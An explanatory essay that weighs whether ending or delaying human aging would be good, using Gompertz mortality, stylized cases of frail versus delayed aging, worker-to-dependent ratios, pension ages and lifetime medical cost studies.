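# Would ending aging be good for the world? Population ethics, medical costs and the ratio of workers to dependents

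## What it would mean to end aging

Aging, or senescence, is the biological decline that makes illness and death more likely with each year of adulthood. Ending aging would mean stopping that decline, or at least delaying it for much longer than the human body does now. Either would extend human lives by decades or more, which is called radical life extension. Whether that would be good for the world is partly a factual question about who would work, who would need support, what medicine would cost and how many people there would be. It is also a moral question, because the world may have room for fewer people if each of them lives longer.

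The economist Kevin Kuruc and the philosopher David Manley argue in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging* that delaying aging would have enormous social benefits under a wide range of ethical views. In *The Biology of Aging*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board also sees large potential gains, but warns that longer lives without longer health could cause some public health systems to collapse. These claims are compatible because they concern different ways of living longer, and some of the disagreement over ending aging comes from people picturing different ones.

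### A risk that doubles every eight years

Biologists describe aging as a loss of function, a weaker ability to recover from wounds and infections, and a growing susceptibility to disease. Kuruc and Manley describe aging, or senescence, as damage that builds up faster than the body can repair it, and distinguish it from maturation, in which healthy cells do what their DNA codes for.

For questions about populations, one number captures most of this: a person's chance of dying within the next year. Uri Alon's textbook chapter *Basic facts of aging* traces it through a human life. The risk is high in the first year, drops to a minimum in childhood, climbs in the teens and levels off in early adulthood. From about age 30 it doubles roughly every eight years. Benjamin Gompertz, a mathematician who computed life tables for an insurance company, discovered the pattern in 1825, and with one later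 addition the formula is

h(x) = b·e^(αx) + h₀

Here h(x) is the yearly risk of death at age x, b sets the level of the part that comes from aging, α sets how steeply that part rises, and h₀ is a constant risk from outside causes such as accidents. Doubling every eight years corresponds to an α of about 0.087. If aging puts someone's risk at 0.1 percent at 30, the same person faces about 3 percent at 70 and nearly 13 percent at 86. (The rise slows after 80 or so, and past 100 the risk seems to flatten out at around 50 percent a year.)

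Death rates rise with age at a surprisingly similar pace across human populations. Skulachev, Shilovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Perspectives of Homo sapiens lifespan extension*, cite a doubling time of seven to eight years even where overall death rates are very different, though it varies more among small hunter-gatherer groups. Rich and poor countries differ mainly in how many children die and how many adults die of outside causes.

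The risk of death doubles about every eight years of adult life, so even halving it at every adult age would give people only about eight more years. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky recounts estimates that curing cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy and curing heart disease about four and a half, while curing all fatal diseases together would bring it to about 90. The gains are small because someone cured of cancer at 82 still has the heart, brain and immune system of an 82-year-old.

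So people can live longer without aging more slowly. Lifespan is the number of years a person lives, and healthspan is the number of those years spent in good health. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the gap between them is growing around the world. Olshansky expects it to keep growing as long as doctors treat one disease at a time without slowing aging, because the survivors live on into ages at which frailty and disability are common.

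People would still die if aging ended. In early adulthood, when aging has barely begun to matter, accidents, suicide and homicide kill about 3 people in 10,000 each year, according to *Basic facts of aging*, and infections kill some young people too. Steele (2026) points out in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* that someone who didn't age would eventually die in an accident, such as being hit by a bus. Some of these deaths would become rarer, though, because an old body copes worse with infections and accidents. Kuruc and Manley note that old age is a major risk factor for dying of either.

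An ageless population would have a constant risk of death, so the same fraction of people would die every year. The average time left to live would be one divided by the yearly risk at every age, so a healthy 500-year-old could expect as many further years as a healthy 20-year-old.

### Four simple cases

Four cases are enough to keep the possibilities apart. The first, the baseline, is roughly the pattern of a rich country today.

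| Case | Length of life | Working ages | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 years | 20 to 65 | Decline sets in as it does now |
| Added frail years | 100 years | 20 to 65 | Decline sets in as early as now and lasts 20 years longer |
| Delayed aging | 100 years | 20 to 85 | Decline sets in 20 years later |
| No aging | about 1,000 years on average | 20 onward | No decline |

People could live to 100 either by spending more years frail or by aging later. Because the lifespan is the same, any difference between the two comes from people's health and the work it allows them to do.

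Delayed aging is based on a hypothetical treatment that Kuruc and Manley use for their estimates. It postpones decline by 20 years without changing how long the decline lasts, so healthspan and lifespan grow by the same amount. On the Gompertz curve, the whole rise in the risk of death from aging happens 20 years later. Twenty years is two and a half doublings of that risk, so at any later age it falls to between a fifth and a sixth of its former level.

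The no-aging case holds the yearly risk of death at 0.1 percent for life, about the risk a 25-year-old American faces now. One divided by 0.001 gives the average of 1,000 years. Half of all people would die before the age of about 700, and roughly one in seven would live past 2,000. The average is somewhat cautious, because a 0.1 percent risk leaves some room for infections and the diseases that strike young adults. Physics Van's *Mortality Stats* (2011), a University of Illinois question-and-answer page, used only the American death rate from accidents, 60 per 100,000 a year, and calculated a typical lifetime of about 1,600 years if nothing else killed people. The lower rate for young adults in *Basic facts of aging* would imply more than 3,000 years.

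These cases are simplifications, not forecasts. Real people die at every age, many 40-year-olds have no job, and some 75-year-olds do. A person who could work until 85 might not want to, or might not find an employer willing to hire them, and no one knows what a 300-year-old would choose to do. The cases also compare settled societies and leave out the transition, when a treatment would arrive in a population that included people who were already old and retired.

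Two measures describe the balance between workers and the people they support. The dependency ratio is the number of people who do not work divided by the number who do. The worker share is the fraction of the whole population that works. Each can be calculated from the other. In the baseline, if every generation is the same size, 45 of every 80 people are of working age and 35 are not, so the dependency ratio is about 0.78 and the worker share is about 56 percent. Of the 35 dependents, 20 are children and young people and only 15 are retired.

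Official statistics classify people by fixed ages, typically counting everyone 65 and over as dependent whether or not they work. This is an acceptable approximation for present populations, but if aging were delayed, it would misclassify every worker between 65 and 85 as dependent.

### One long life or two shorter ones

Even if the economics of ending aging turned out well, a moral puzzle would remain. For example, is it better for one person to live 160 years, or for two people to live 80 years each, with the second born when the first dies?

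If every year is equally good, both histories contain 160 good years, and exactly one person is alive at every moment. The two histories are then equally good if all that matters is the sum of well-being. Many people feel that one is better. The single long life involves one death instead of two, and it leaves time for projects that do not fit into 80 years. But with two shorter lives, the second person gets to live at all, and it can seem greedy for one person to take a span that would have been enough for two. Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has examined this comparison.

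The assumption that all the years are equally good leaves out an economic difference. Two lives of 80 years include two childhoods and, as things stand, two old ages, while one life of 160 years includes one childhood and an amount of old age that depends on what happened to aging. Somebody has to support people in those stages, so in practice the two histories would probably not be equally prosperous, and the moral comparison would start from years that are not equally good.

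Kuruc and Manley largely avoid the puzzle. They argue that delaying aging lets the *same* number of people live more and better years, and it's hard to find an ethical view on which that is bad. But if people had fewer children because they expected to live much longer, or because the world was crowded, we would again have to choose between one long life and two shorter ones.

### The state of the science in late 2026

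The rate of aging is not fixed. Mice live about two years, while bowhead whales and Greenland sharks live for centuries (Venki Ramakrishnan, in *Will we ever achieve immortality?*). The usual explanation is evolutionary. A mouse that a predator will probably eat within a year gains little from a body built to last ten, so natural selection favors fast growth and early breeding over repair. Without predators, selection favors repair more strongly. Kuruc and Manley give the example of an isolated population of opossums whose aging slowed within a few thousand years.

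In the laboratory, silencing a single gene in the insulin-signaling pathway nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm. The essay *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* credits this early result with starting the modern field of aging research. The best interventions now extend life up to threefold in worms and by up to 50 percent in mice, according to *Basic facts of aging*. The drug rapamycin has lengthened healthspan in every animal model tested, by 25 percent in mice. People may not gain as much, because the gains are much smaller in mice than in worms, and human bodies already repair themselves far better than mouse bodies do.

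The most ambitious approach is cellular reprogramming, which uses proteins that switch genes on and off to return a cell to a younger state. Too strong a dose kills cells or causes cancer, so the process has to be stopped partway. Max (2026) reports in *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* that mice with progeria, a disease of premature aging, lived 30 percent longer on average after a carefully limited treatment. Progeria is not ordinary aging, so the result is somewhat weaker evidence that reprogramming would slow ordinary aging. In April 2026 a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma became the first person to receive ER-100, a reprogramming therapy from Life Biosciences that is injected into the eye. The trial will cover 12 glaucoma patients and may last up to five years. It mainly tests safety but will also track the patients' vision (Life Biosciences 2026). Even a complete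 success would show that the method can repair an optic nerve, not that it slowed a person's aging.

Other human trials are further along but have less radical aims. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, senolytics, drugs that clear out worn-out cells which have stopped dividing, have shown some promise against diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and osteoporosis. The US drug regulator has approved a trial of metformin, a common diabetes drug, as the first to target aging itself. Results for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs, were reported in September 2026. Six separate "aging clocks", models that estimate biological age from proteins in the blood, all gave younger readings for the same 43 patients after 12 weeks on the drug, according to The News International's *AI-designed drug also slowed biological aging, study finds* (2026). The agreement is interesting,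 but the blood might look younger simply because the lungs are less sick. Researchers still have to separate an effect on aging from the effect of treating the disease, as Garth (2026) notes in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*.

No one has yet proved that any treatment slows human aging, partly because humans live so long. A definitive test of whether eating less slows aging would have to follow hundreds of people over their whole lives, says the Harvard biologist William Mair in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024). Nobody can run such a study. Aging clocks are an attempt to get around this problem, so what they measure matters a great deal.

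Olshansky is the best-known sceptic about large gains in life expectancy. In 1990 he and his colleagues predicted that it would level off at around 85. In 2024 they examined data from ten of the places where people live longest and found that the rise had slowed since 1990. WISH-TV's *Most of today's children are unlikely to live to 100, study says* reported that 5.1 percent of girls and 1.8 percent of boys born in those places in 2019 can expect to reach 100. The 2024 paper concluded that without slower biological aging, "radical human life extension is implausible in this century".

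Olshansky holds that aging is "inherently modifiable" and wants more research on modifying it, though for the sake of healthspan. Mair accepts the paper's findings but adds that nobody was trying to slow aging during the years it covers, so its data cannot show what would happen if someone succeeded. The data do count against the hope that ordinary medical progress alone will raise life expectancy to 100. They also make "longevity escape velocity", the point at which life expectancy rises by more than a year every year, look distant. By Steele's figures, it now rises by a couple of months a year.

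It is also unclear how far even a successful treatment could extend life. Steele notes that many estimates of the maximum human lifespan are near 150 years. *Scientists May Have Found the Ultimate Limit of the Human Lifespan* (Fike, 2026) describes a model in which random DNA mutations still cap lifespan after medicine has fixed the reversible parts of aging. Long-lived brain cells are among the most vulnerable (Starr, 2026, *Ultimate Limit of The Human Lifespan May Be Identified, Study Suggests*). That fits a more general point about aging, that damage can build up over decades only in cells the body does not replace. However, the cap comes from a model, which assumes that the mutations themselves will remain impossible to repair.

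Guesses about timing vary with temperament. David Sinclair, the Harvard geneticist who helped invent ER-100 and co-founded the company testing it, told Max that he hoped for widely available medicines against "aspects of aging" within 20 years. Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte, who ran the progeria experiment, guessed that reversing any of aging's main features might take 30 years. Some leaders of AI companies expect much faster progress across medicine. Delayed aging is a less remote prospect than no aging. It would require an average life of 100 years, well below the 122 reached by Jeanne Calment, the longest-lived person on record, who died in 1997. No aging would require an average more than six times the proposed ceiling of 150.

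## How longer lives change the ratio of workers to dependents

Longer lives can raise or lower the number of people each worker supports, depending on how many of the extra years people work. The arithmetic is simplest for a stationary population, whose size and age structure stay constant.

### Working years divided by lifespan

Suppose that a million people are born each year and all of them live to 80. There are then a million people of every age from 0 to 79, or 80 million in total, and 45 million of them are between 20 and 65. Doubling the births would double both numbers, so the fraction who work depends only on how people divide up their lives:

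worker share = W/E

If a person lives E years and works for W of them, and everyone who isn't working counts as a dependent, the dependency ratio is (E − W)/W. The formula also works when people die at different ages, if E is life expectancy at birth and W is the number of years the average newborn will go on to work.

| Case | Working years / lifespan | Worker share | Dependents per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
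| Baseline | 45/80 | 56% | 0.78 |
| Added frail years | 45/100 | 45% | 1.22 |
| Delayed aging | 65/100 | 65% | 0.54 |
| No aging | every year from age 20 | 98% | 0.02 |

So the same 20 extra years can raise the number of dependents per worker by more than half or cut it by almost a third. With delayed aging, people still spend 20 years growing up and 15 years retired, so the worker share is 1 − 35/E for a life of E years. The share rises more slowly as lives get longer, from 65 percent at 100 years to 71 percent at 120 and 78 percent at 160. Without aging, nobody becomes frail from old age, and only the young are dependents. At a yearly death risk of 0.1 percent, e^(−0.02) of the population, or 98 percent, is 20 or older.

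### The 56 percent threshold

The same formula gives a test for any extension of life. If people live e more years and work w of them, the new worker share is (W + w)/(E + e). Multiplying out, this is larger than W/E only if

w/e > W/E

The ratio of workers to dependents improves only if people work a larger fraction of the added years than they worked of their lives before. In the baseline, people work 56 percent of their lives. If they lived 20 years longer, they would have to work 11 and a quarter of those years, retiring a little after 76, to keep the ratio the same. They work none of the added years in the frail case and all of them when aging is delayed.

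The threshold always equals the current worker share, so it differs between societies. If a fifth of the people between 20 and 65 had no job, the baseline share and the threshold would both be 45 percent. The threshold also rises as the worker share rises. Once delayed aging has brought the share to 65 percent, the next extension will raise it further only if people work more than 65 percent of the added years.

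In the no-aging case, adults could take about three years off in every seven and the worker share would stay roughly at its baseline level. But if they worked from 20 to 65 and then retired for good, only about 4 percent of the population would be working, and each worker would have 22 dependents. A society could support that many dependents only if machines did most of the work.

All of this counts heads. It ignores how much each worker produces and how much each dependent needs, which matter for income.

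### Children and shrinking populations

In a stationary population, women have about two children each however long they live, but longer lives make children a smaller share of the population. Under-20s make up a quarter of the population when people live to 80, a fifth when they live to 100 and a fiftieth when nobody ages. If women who didn't age had more than about two children each, the population would grow and the worker share would be lower. With growth of 1 percent a year, about a fifth of an ageless population would be under 20, and the worker share would be 80 percent. That is still far above the baseline, though the population could not keep growing forever.

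Most rich countries have the opposite problem. In *The Demographic Outlook* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates American fertility at 1.58 births per woman in 2026 and projects that it will fall to 1.53 by 2036. Both figures are below the 2.1 needed to replace each generation. Without immigration, a population with that fertility would eventually shrink by about 1 percent a year. Each year would have about 1 percent fewer births than the year before, so older age groups would outnumber younger ones.

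Low birth rates hardly change the share of workers in the baseline case. Retired people rise from 19 to 25 percent of the population, but children fall from 25 to 18 percent, so the share of workers stays close to 56 percent. With delayed aging, it also stays steady, at about 65 percent. It drops from 45 to 40 percent in the frail case, because most older people are retired and they make up more of a shrinking population.

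The timing matters too. When births fall, there are fewer children to support right away, and the shortage of workers comes decades later. The projections in the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Area Population on July 1 and Dependency Ratios* (2026) have this shape. They count everyone under 20 or over 64 as a dependent. In the projection with the lowest fertility, there are 0.76 dependents per person of working age in 2050, fewer than the 0.80 of the main projection, but by 2100 there are 1.05 against 0.89. (The projections also differ in their assumptions about death rates and immigration, so fertility explains only part of the gap.)

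### Where the ratios stand now

By the same definition, the United States has 0.74 dependents per person of working age in 2026, close to the baseline's 0.78. The ratio peaked at 0.95 in 1966, when the country had 81 million people under 20 and 19 million aged 65 or over. The main projection is for it to rise to 0.90 in the mid-2080s, with most dependents then aged 65 or over.

The usual statistics look more alarming because they leave out children and compare only the old with people of working age. Kearney and Pardue (2026) report in *Demographic Headwinds* that the number of older Americans per 100 people of working age barely moved between 1985 and 2005, from 17.6 to 17.9, and then jumped to 27.2 by 2025. CBO counts 2.7 people aged 25 to 64 for each person 65 or older and projects that this will fall to 2.2 over the next three decades. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI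 Trustees Report* compares people who pay into the public pension system with people who draw from it, including those with disabilities. There were 2.6 workers per beneficiary in 2025, and the report's main projection is 1.9 by 2075.

Other countries are aging faster. The 38 mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had 22 people aged 65 and over per 100 people aged 20 to 64 in 2000. That number rose to 33 in 2025, and the OECD projects 52 in 2050, according to *Global Pensions at a Glance* in the trade magazine Chief Investment Officer. In *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026), the U.S. Census Bureau projects that the share of people 65 and over will rise from 10.5 percent in 2025 to 19.6 percent in 2060 worldwide, and will reach 41 percent in South Korea. The number of workers per dependent is still rising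 in the poorest countries, but Gruss, Huang and colleagues (2025), economists writing for the International Monetary Fund, expect the working-age share to be falling in most of them by 2070.

Falling birth rates cause much of this. The Social Security Administration attributes the rising number of beneficiaries per worker mainly to large generations retiring and smaller ones replacing them, and partly to longer lives. None of these projections assumes that anyone slows aging. CBO projects that American life expectancy will rise only from 79.0 years to 82.3 by 2056.

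A fairly small change in working lives would offset the American trend. In the main Social Security projection, 102.5 million people will be 65 or over in 2085. If 19 million of them counted as workers rather than dependents, the ratio would return to its 2026 level.

### Why a fixed age of 65 misleads

The official old-age ratio doesn't reflect such a change because its numerator is the population aged 65 and over (Our World in Data, *Old-age dependency ratio*, 2026). The demographers Warren Sanderson and Sergei Scherbov prefer a prospective measure, in which old age begins when a person's remaining life expectancy falls below 15 years, an idea the demographer Norman Ryder proposed in 1975. French women reached that point at 58.4 in 1900 and at 74.6 in 2012. For Americans, the threshold was about 65 in 1970 and 72 just before the Covid-19 pandemic, and it should reach 76 by 2050, according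 to figures cited in *Population Aging and Economic Growth* (Kotschy and Bloom, 2023).

Whether longer lives raise or lower the share of people counted as old can depend on the threshold for old age. *Faster Increases in Human Life Expectancy Could Lead to Slower Population Aging* (Sanderson and Scherbov, 2015) projected the German population to 2050 with the same birth rates and migration but different gains in life expectancy. If life expectancy stopped rising, 27.8 percent of Germans would be 65 or over in 2050, compared with 32.9 percent with the expected gains. But the share with 15 years or less to live would be lower with the gains, at 19.7 percent rather than 20.5 percent. The projections showed the same pattern in all 39 European countries examined.

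Even 19.7 percent is well above the 14.8 percent of 2013, because Germans have had few children. A moving threshold corrects for longer lives but not for low birth rates. The correction is still large. *A demographic perspective on longevity and healthspan* (Vignoli, Strozza and colleagues, 2026) finds that the old-age ratio for women in the European Union has risen to around 40 percent with a fixed threshold of 65, while the prospective version has stayed around 20 percent since 1990. *Choosing between the UN's alternative views of population aging* (Sanderson and Scherbov, 2020) shows that the world's population aged continuously from 1950 if old age starts at 65, but grew younger until 2015 on the prospective measure.

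For the four cases, the two definitions give these numbers of dependents per worker, counting everyone under 20 as a dependent too:

| Case | Actual | Old at 65 | Old with 15 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Added frail years | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.54 |
| Delayed aging | 0.54 | 1.22 | 0.54 |
| No aging | 0.02 | 22 | 0.02 |

The fixed age is badly wrong whenever people stay healthy and keep working, by a factor of about a thousand in the no-aging case. But the prospective measure is wrong in the frail case. If people live to 100 but their health still fails at 65, it counts a 70-year-old as a potential worker because they have 30 years left, even though they are too ill to work.

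So the prospective measure is useful only to the extent that remaining years track health. Sanderson and Scherbov defend it with historical data from 11 European populations. People at the prospective threshold had about the same risk of dying within five years in every period and place, whereas the risk at 65 varied widely. This is weaker support than it seems, because remaining life expectancy is itself calculated from death rates. Kotschy and Bloom compared the threshold with actual measures of health. It tends to be higher where older people have a stronger grip, remember more words from a list and have fewer health problems, but each of these accounts for less than a tenth of its variation within countries. Kotschy and Bloom treat the fixed and prospective definitions as two bounds, one in which people work no longer than before and one in which working lives lengthen along with life.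 I think that describes what the measures can do, as long as nobody takes the optimistic bound for a forecast.

Recent history lies between the bounds. Vignoli and colleagues report that life expectancy at 60 has risen twice as fast as healthy life expectancy at that age. If only half of the added years are healthy, even people who worked through all of those healthy years would fall short of the 56 percent threshold. The U.S. Census Bureau likewise finds that Americans spent a smaller fraction of their years after 60 in full health in 2019 than in 2000. Gruss and colleagues, however, report that healthy life expectancy worldwide has kept pace with life expectancy over the past two decades, and their surveys suggest that 70-year-olds in 2022 were as frail as 56-year-olds in 2000. These sources may disagree partly because worldwide figures that start at birth also include improvements in the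 health of the young.

### The people already retired

Suppose that the delayed-aging treatment reaches everyone in the baseline population at once, and assume pessimistically that people who have already retired live 20 years longer and never work again. Nobody would join them in retirement for 20 years, because people turning 65 would keep working until 85. For every 80 people at the start, the number of dependents would stay at 35 during that time, while the number of workers grew by one each year. The worker share would rise steadily from 56 percent to 61 percent after ten years and 65 percent after 20.

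If people kept retiring at 65, the same 20 years would lower the share to 45 percent, as in the frail case, even though the retirees would be healthy.

A treatment that worked only for people who started it before 40 would take longer to have any effect. The share of the population that works would not change for 25 years, until the oldest treated people reached 65 and kept working. With treated people working past 65 and untreated people still dying at 80, the share would rise to about 76 percent after 45 years. It would then fall gradually to 65 percent as the treated generations began to retire.

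Pension ages therefore matter a great deal. In a system where today's workers pay for today's pensions, the contribution rate is the average pension as a fraction of the average wage, multiplied by the number of retirees per worker. If the average pension is half the average wage, workers pay about 17 percent of their wages in the baseline, 39 percent with added frail years and less than 12 percent with delayed aging. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) projects that, if retirement ages stay fixed and pensions keep pace with average incomes, the average payroll tax worldwide would rise from 13.1 percent in 2017 to 25.4 percent in 2100, even with only ordinary gains in life expectancy.

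Governments have begun to raise pension ages. Across the OECD, men who retired in 2024 could draw a full pension at 64.7 on average, and women at 63.9. Under current law, those averages will rise to 66.4 and 65.9 for people who started work that year. The future ages range from 62 in Luxembourg and Slovenia to 70 or more in Denmark, Estonia, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. The Portugal News (2025) lists those five among eight countries that tie the pension age to life expectancy. Such a link would raise the pension age automatically if aging slowed, though how far depends on the formula. Raising it by two-thirds of every gain in life expectancy would clear the 56 percent threshold, provided people worked until they reached it, but raising it by half would not.

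### Whether healthy people would keep working

Raising the pension age doesn't ensure that older people can find work or want it. The best evidence that better health leads to longer careers is suggestive. Using surveys of about a million people aged 50 and over in 41 countries, Gruss and colleagues found that a decade's typical improvement in cognitive ability was associated with a rise of about 20 percentage points in the chance of working or looking for work and, among those with jobs, about six more hours of work a week. Some of this association may arise because having a job helps to keep people sharp. Kearney and Pardue also credit better health with allowing many older Americans to postpone retirement.

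People also retire because they dislike their work, have to care for a spouse or parent, or can afford to stop. Kotschy and Bloom say the gains from longer working lives depend on people's retirement preferences and on whether labor markets and social policy help keep older workers productive. Vignoli and colleagues add that some people are able to work longer than others, so they would replace a single retirement age with gradual retirement and earlier exits for people in poor health or demanding jobs. Delayed aging would weaken the health argument for early exits, but decades of heavy labor could still wear people out.

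Most people would have a financial reason to work longer if they lived to 100, because savings meant for 15 years of retirement would not last 35. With no aging, the incentive is less clear. Someone who saved half of their income at a real return of 2 percent would, after 35 years, have a fund whose interest matched their spending, and could live on it for centuries. Not everyone could do this at once, because somebody has to produce what the retirees buy. As more people tried, workers would become scarce and wages would rise, while the growing savings would push down the return. Benzell and colleagues find a milder version of this in their model, where the return on capital falls from 5.9 percent in 2017 to 1.6 percent in 2100 as populations age. The worker share in an ageless society would probably settle well below 98 percent, with people taking long breaks or retiring more than once.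 Many people could do so before the society had as many dependents per worker as rich countries have today.

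## Whether universal good health would lower medical costs

Much of what workers pay to support other people goes to medical care. The economist Dana Goldman, who led the best-known simulation of delayed aging, said in an interview, Alliance for Aging Research's *Aging and the U.S. Population* (2016), that delayed aging would not pay for itself through lower health spending, "quite the contrary". Yet a population that stayed healthy for longer would seem to need less care. Whether Goldman is right depends largely on whether we count the cost of a year of life or the cost of a whole life.

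### Cost per year and cost per lifetime

Suppose that everyone needs $3,000 of routine care a year and then goes through one final decline that costs $400,000. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Someone who lives E years has a lifetime cost of 3,000 × E + 400,000 dollars, and dividing by E gives the average cost per year of life:

cost per year = 3,000 + 400,000/E

If the final decline costs the same when aging is delayed, living to 100 instead of 80 adds only 20 years of routine care, which raises lifetime cost by $60,000. The average cost per year falls by $1,000 because the cost of the final decline is spread over 100 years instead of 80. In the frail case, people are ill for the 20 added years, and each of those years costs $20,000 more than a year of routine care.

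| Case | Lifetime cost | Cost per person per year | Cost per worker per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $640,000 | $8,000 | $14,200 |
| Added frail years | $1,100,000 | $11,000 | $24,400 |
| Delayed aging | $700,000 | $7,000 | $10,800 |
| No aging | $3,400,000 | $3,400 | $3,500 |

The last column divides the cost per person by the worker share, which comes to the same thing as dividing lifetime cost by working years. (The no-aging figures are probably a little high, since most people would die of accidents or infections without a long decline first.)

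Medical costs can reasonably be counted per year or per lifetime. If the population stays the same size, a country's medical spending depends on the cost per person per year. If the number of births stays the same, longer lives make the population larger, and spending depends on the lifetime cost per person. In the second case, delayed aging would raise total medical spending by 9 percent. But it would also raise the number of people by 25 percent and workers by 44 percent, so each worker would pay about a quarter less.

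Longer lives lower the average medical cost per year of life only if the added years cost less than the current average, which is $8,000 in the baseline. An added year costs $3,000 with delayed aging and $23,000 in the frail case.

If the treatment reached the whole baseline population at once, nobody would begin the final decline for 20 years, and medical spending would drop to $3,000 a person. After that, as many people as before would go through the decline each year, in a population a quarter larger. A budget forecast that covered only the first 20 years would overstate the permanent saving, because much of the drop in spending would be temporary.

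The delay still has value because, at an interest rate of 3 percent, $400,000 left in the bank for one more year earns $12,000, while the extra year of routine care costs $3,000. If aging slowed, people would eventually spend more on care, but at any interest rate above 0.75 percent they would have to set aside less money today to pay for a lifetime of it.

### Age, illness and nearness to death

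The example assumes that old people need expensive care because their health has declined. If age itself were the cause, a healthy 90-year-old would cost as much to care for as a 90-year-old does now, and delaying aging would save no money.

Average medical spending rises steeply with age. Einav and Finkelstein (2026) report in *Elderly Health and Longevity in The US* that it is about $14,000 a year for Americans at 66, $21,000 at 80 and $50,000 at 95 and over. Nursing homes account for almost none of the spending at 66 and about $30,000 of it at the oldest ages.

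In 1999 the economist Peter Zweifel and colleagues examined Swiss insurance records of people's last two years of life and found that, past 65, spending depended on how long people had left to live but not on how old they were. They proposed that the average 80-year-old costs more than the average 65-year-old because a larger share of 80-year-olds are about to die. On this view, longer lives postpone the most expensive years without adding more of them.

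Those records covered only people who were close to death. *Does Age or Life Expectancy Better Predict Health Care Expenditures?* uses predicted life expectancy, so its results also apply to survivors. Once life expectancy is known, age adds little to the prediction of spending. But life expectancy predicts less once measures of health are included, which suggests that nearness to death predicts spending partly because it indicates illness.

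Einav and Finkelstein's data suggest that a 90-year-old with the health of a 70-year-old would cost about as much as a 70-year-old. They sorted people aged 66 and over into five groups by how many of 12 everyday activities, such as bathing or managing money, they had trouble with. Within each group, spending hardly varied with age. Spending was much higher for people with eight or more limitations than for those with four to seven, mostly because of nursing homes.

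### The lifetime costs of healthy people

Healthy people cost less to care for in any given year, but not necessarily over a lifetime. James Lubitz and colleagues used American survey data from 1992 to 1998 to estimate how much 70-year-olds would spend on health care over the rest of their lives. People with more severe disabilities cost an average of $14,100 a year and people in nursing homes $45,400, according to California Healthline's *Health Care for Increased Life Expectancy Not as Costly as Believed*. Healthier people cost less each year but lived longer, so their total spending was similar to that of less healthy people, according to the paper's conclusions, which PNHP's *Health and longevity do not burden Medicare* reprints.

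In a Dutch simulation, good health raised lifetime medical costs. In *Lifetime Medical Costs of Obesity*, van Baal, Polder and colleagues (2008) simulated three groups of 1,000 people from age 20 until everyone had died. The healthy group never smoked and had a normal weight, the second never smoked but was obese, and the third had a normal weight but smoked for life. The healthy group had the lowest costs at every age. Obese people had the highest costs until age 56, and smokers did after that. Yet over a lifetime, the healthy group cost the most and the smokers the least.

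The healthy group had more years to need care. *Does Preventing Obesity Lead to Reduced Health-Care Costs?* (McPherson 2008), a commentary on the simulation, notes that obesity shortened life expectancy by five years and smoking by seven. People who avoided a quick and fairly cheap death from a smoking-related disease went on to get slower and more expensive diseases. An earlier study had found that obesity raises lifetime costs, but van Baal and colleagues point out that it counted costs only up to age 85 and so missed many of the healthy people's expensive years.

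If the smokers and the obese group had lived healthily instead, medical spending would have been lower for about 50 years and higher afterwards. With future costs discounted at 3 percent a year, preventing smoking would have added about €7,100 per person to medical costs, and preventing obesity about €1,800, even if the prevention itself had been free. Prevention would have saved money only at discount rates above 5.7 percent for smoking and 4.7 percent for obesity.

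These thresholds are far above the 0.75 percent of the invented example because the 22 diseases that the simulation tracked separately account for only 15 percent of Dutch health spending, and for everything else van Baal and colleagues gave each survivor the average costs of a person of that age and sex. That is reasonable for someone who gives up smoking, because they still get dementia or arthritis at about the usual age. But delayed aging would postpone those diseases too, so the current averages for 85-year-olds would no longer apply. The Dutch result is good evidence that preventing *some* diseases can raise lifetime costs, but much weaker evidence about delaying nearly all of them.

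### Compression and expansion of illness

The effect on costs depends on how healthy the added years are, which researchers have argued about for almost 50 years. In 1977, Ernest Gruenberg warned of what is now called the expansion of morbidity: medicine was keeping sick people alive, so longer lives would contain more years of illness. In 1980, James Fries predicted the opposite, a compression of morbidity, in which prevention delays disability by more than it delays death and so shortens the period of illness at the end of life. Kenneth Manton proposed a middle position, in which chronic disease becomes more common but less disabling.

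With delayed aging, the final decline lasts as long as before but takes up a smaller fraction of a longer life. Compression in Fries's original sense, which delayed aging doesn't require, would shorten the decline itself and save more. If people lived to 100 and the final decline cost less than $340,000 instead of $400,000, lifetime cost would fall below the baseline's $640,000, and delayed aging would save money by either measure.

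Worldwide data suggest that morbidity is expanding. *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap* (Hay, Nam and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between lifespan and healthspan in 204 countries and territories. The worldwide gap grew from 8.8 years in 1990 to 10.7 in 2023, or from 13.6 to 14.5 percent of lifespan, and it grew everywhere except Palestine. The United States had the largest gap, at 14 years. *Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps Among 183 World Health Organization Member States* (Garmany and Terzic, 2024) finds a similar trend in World Health Organization data, from 8.5 years in 2000 to 9.6 in 2019. Over that period, American women gained a year and a half of life expectancy but no healthy life expectancy.

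Einav and Finkelstein find almost the reverse among older Americans. Between 1993 and 2017, remaining life expectancy at 66 rose from 17.4 to 19.7 years. The time people could expect to live without difficulty in any of the 12 everyday activities rose slightly more, by two and a half years, while the time they could expect to spend in the most disabled group fell by about 30 percent. Health in the last two years of life hardly changed. People mostly became disabled later, as they would on a larger scale if aging were delayed.

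These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measure health differently. Hay and colleagues count years lost to ill health from birth onward, and the largest contributors are conditions such as back pain, depression, anxiety and hearing loss. Some of these often begin long before old age, and the gap widened throughout adult life. Einav and Finkelstein count only people aged 66 and over, and only whether they can manage everyday activities. A 70-year-old with a bad back who still shops and cooks without difficulty is healthy by their measure but partly unhealthy by Hay and colleagues'. Einav and Finkelstein's measure is probably the better guide to medical costs, because severe disability is so expensive. The worldwide data from Hay and colleagues are a better guide to how people feel, and they suggest that slower aging would not remove every common cause of poor health.

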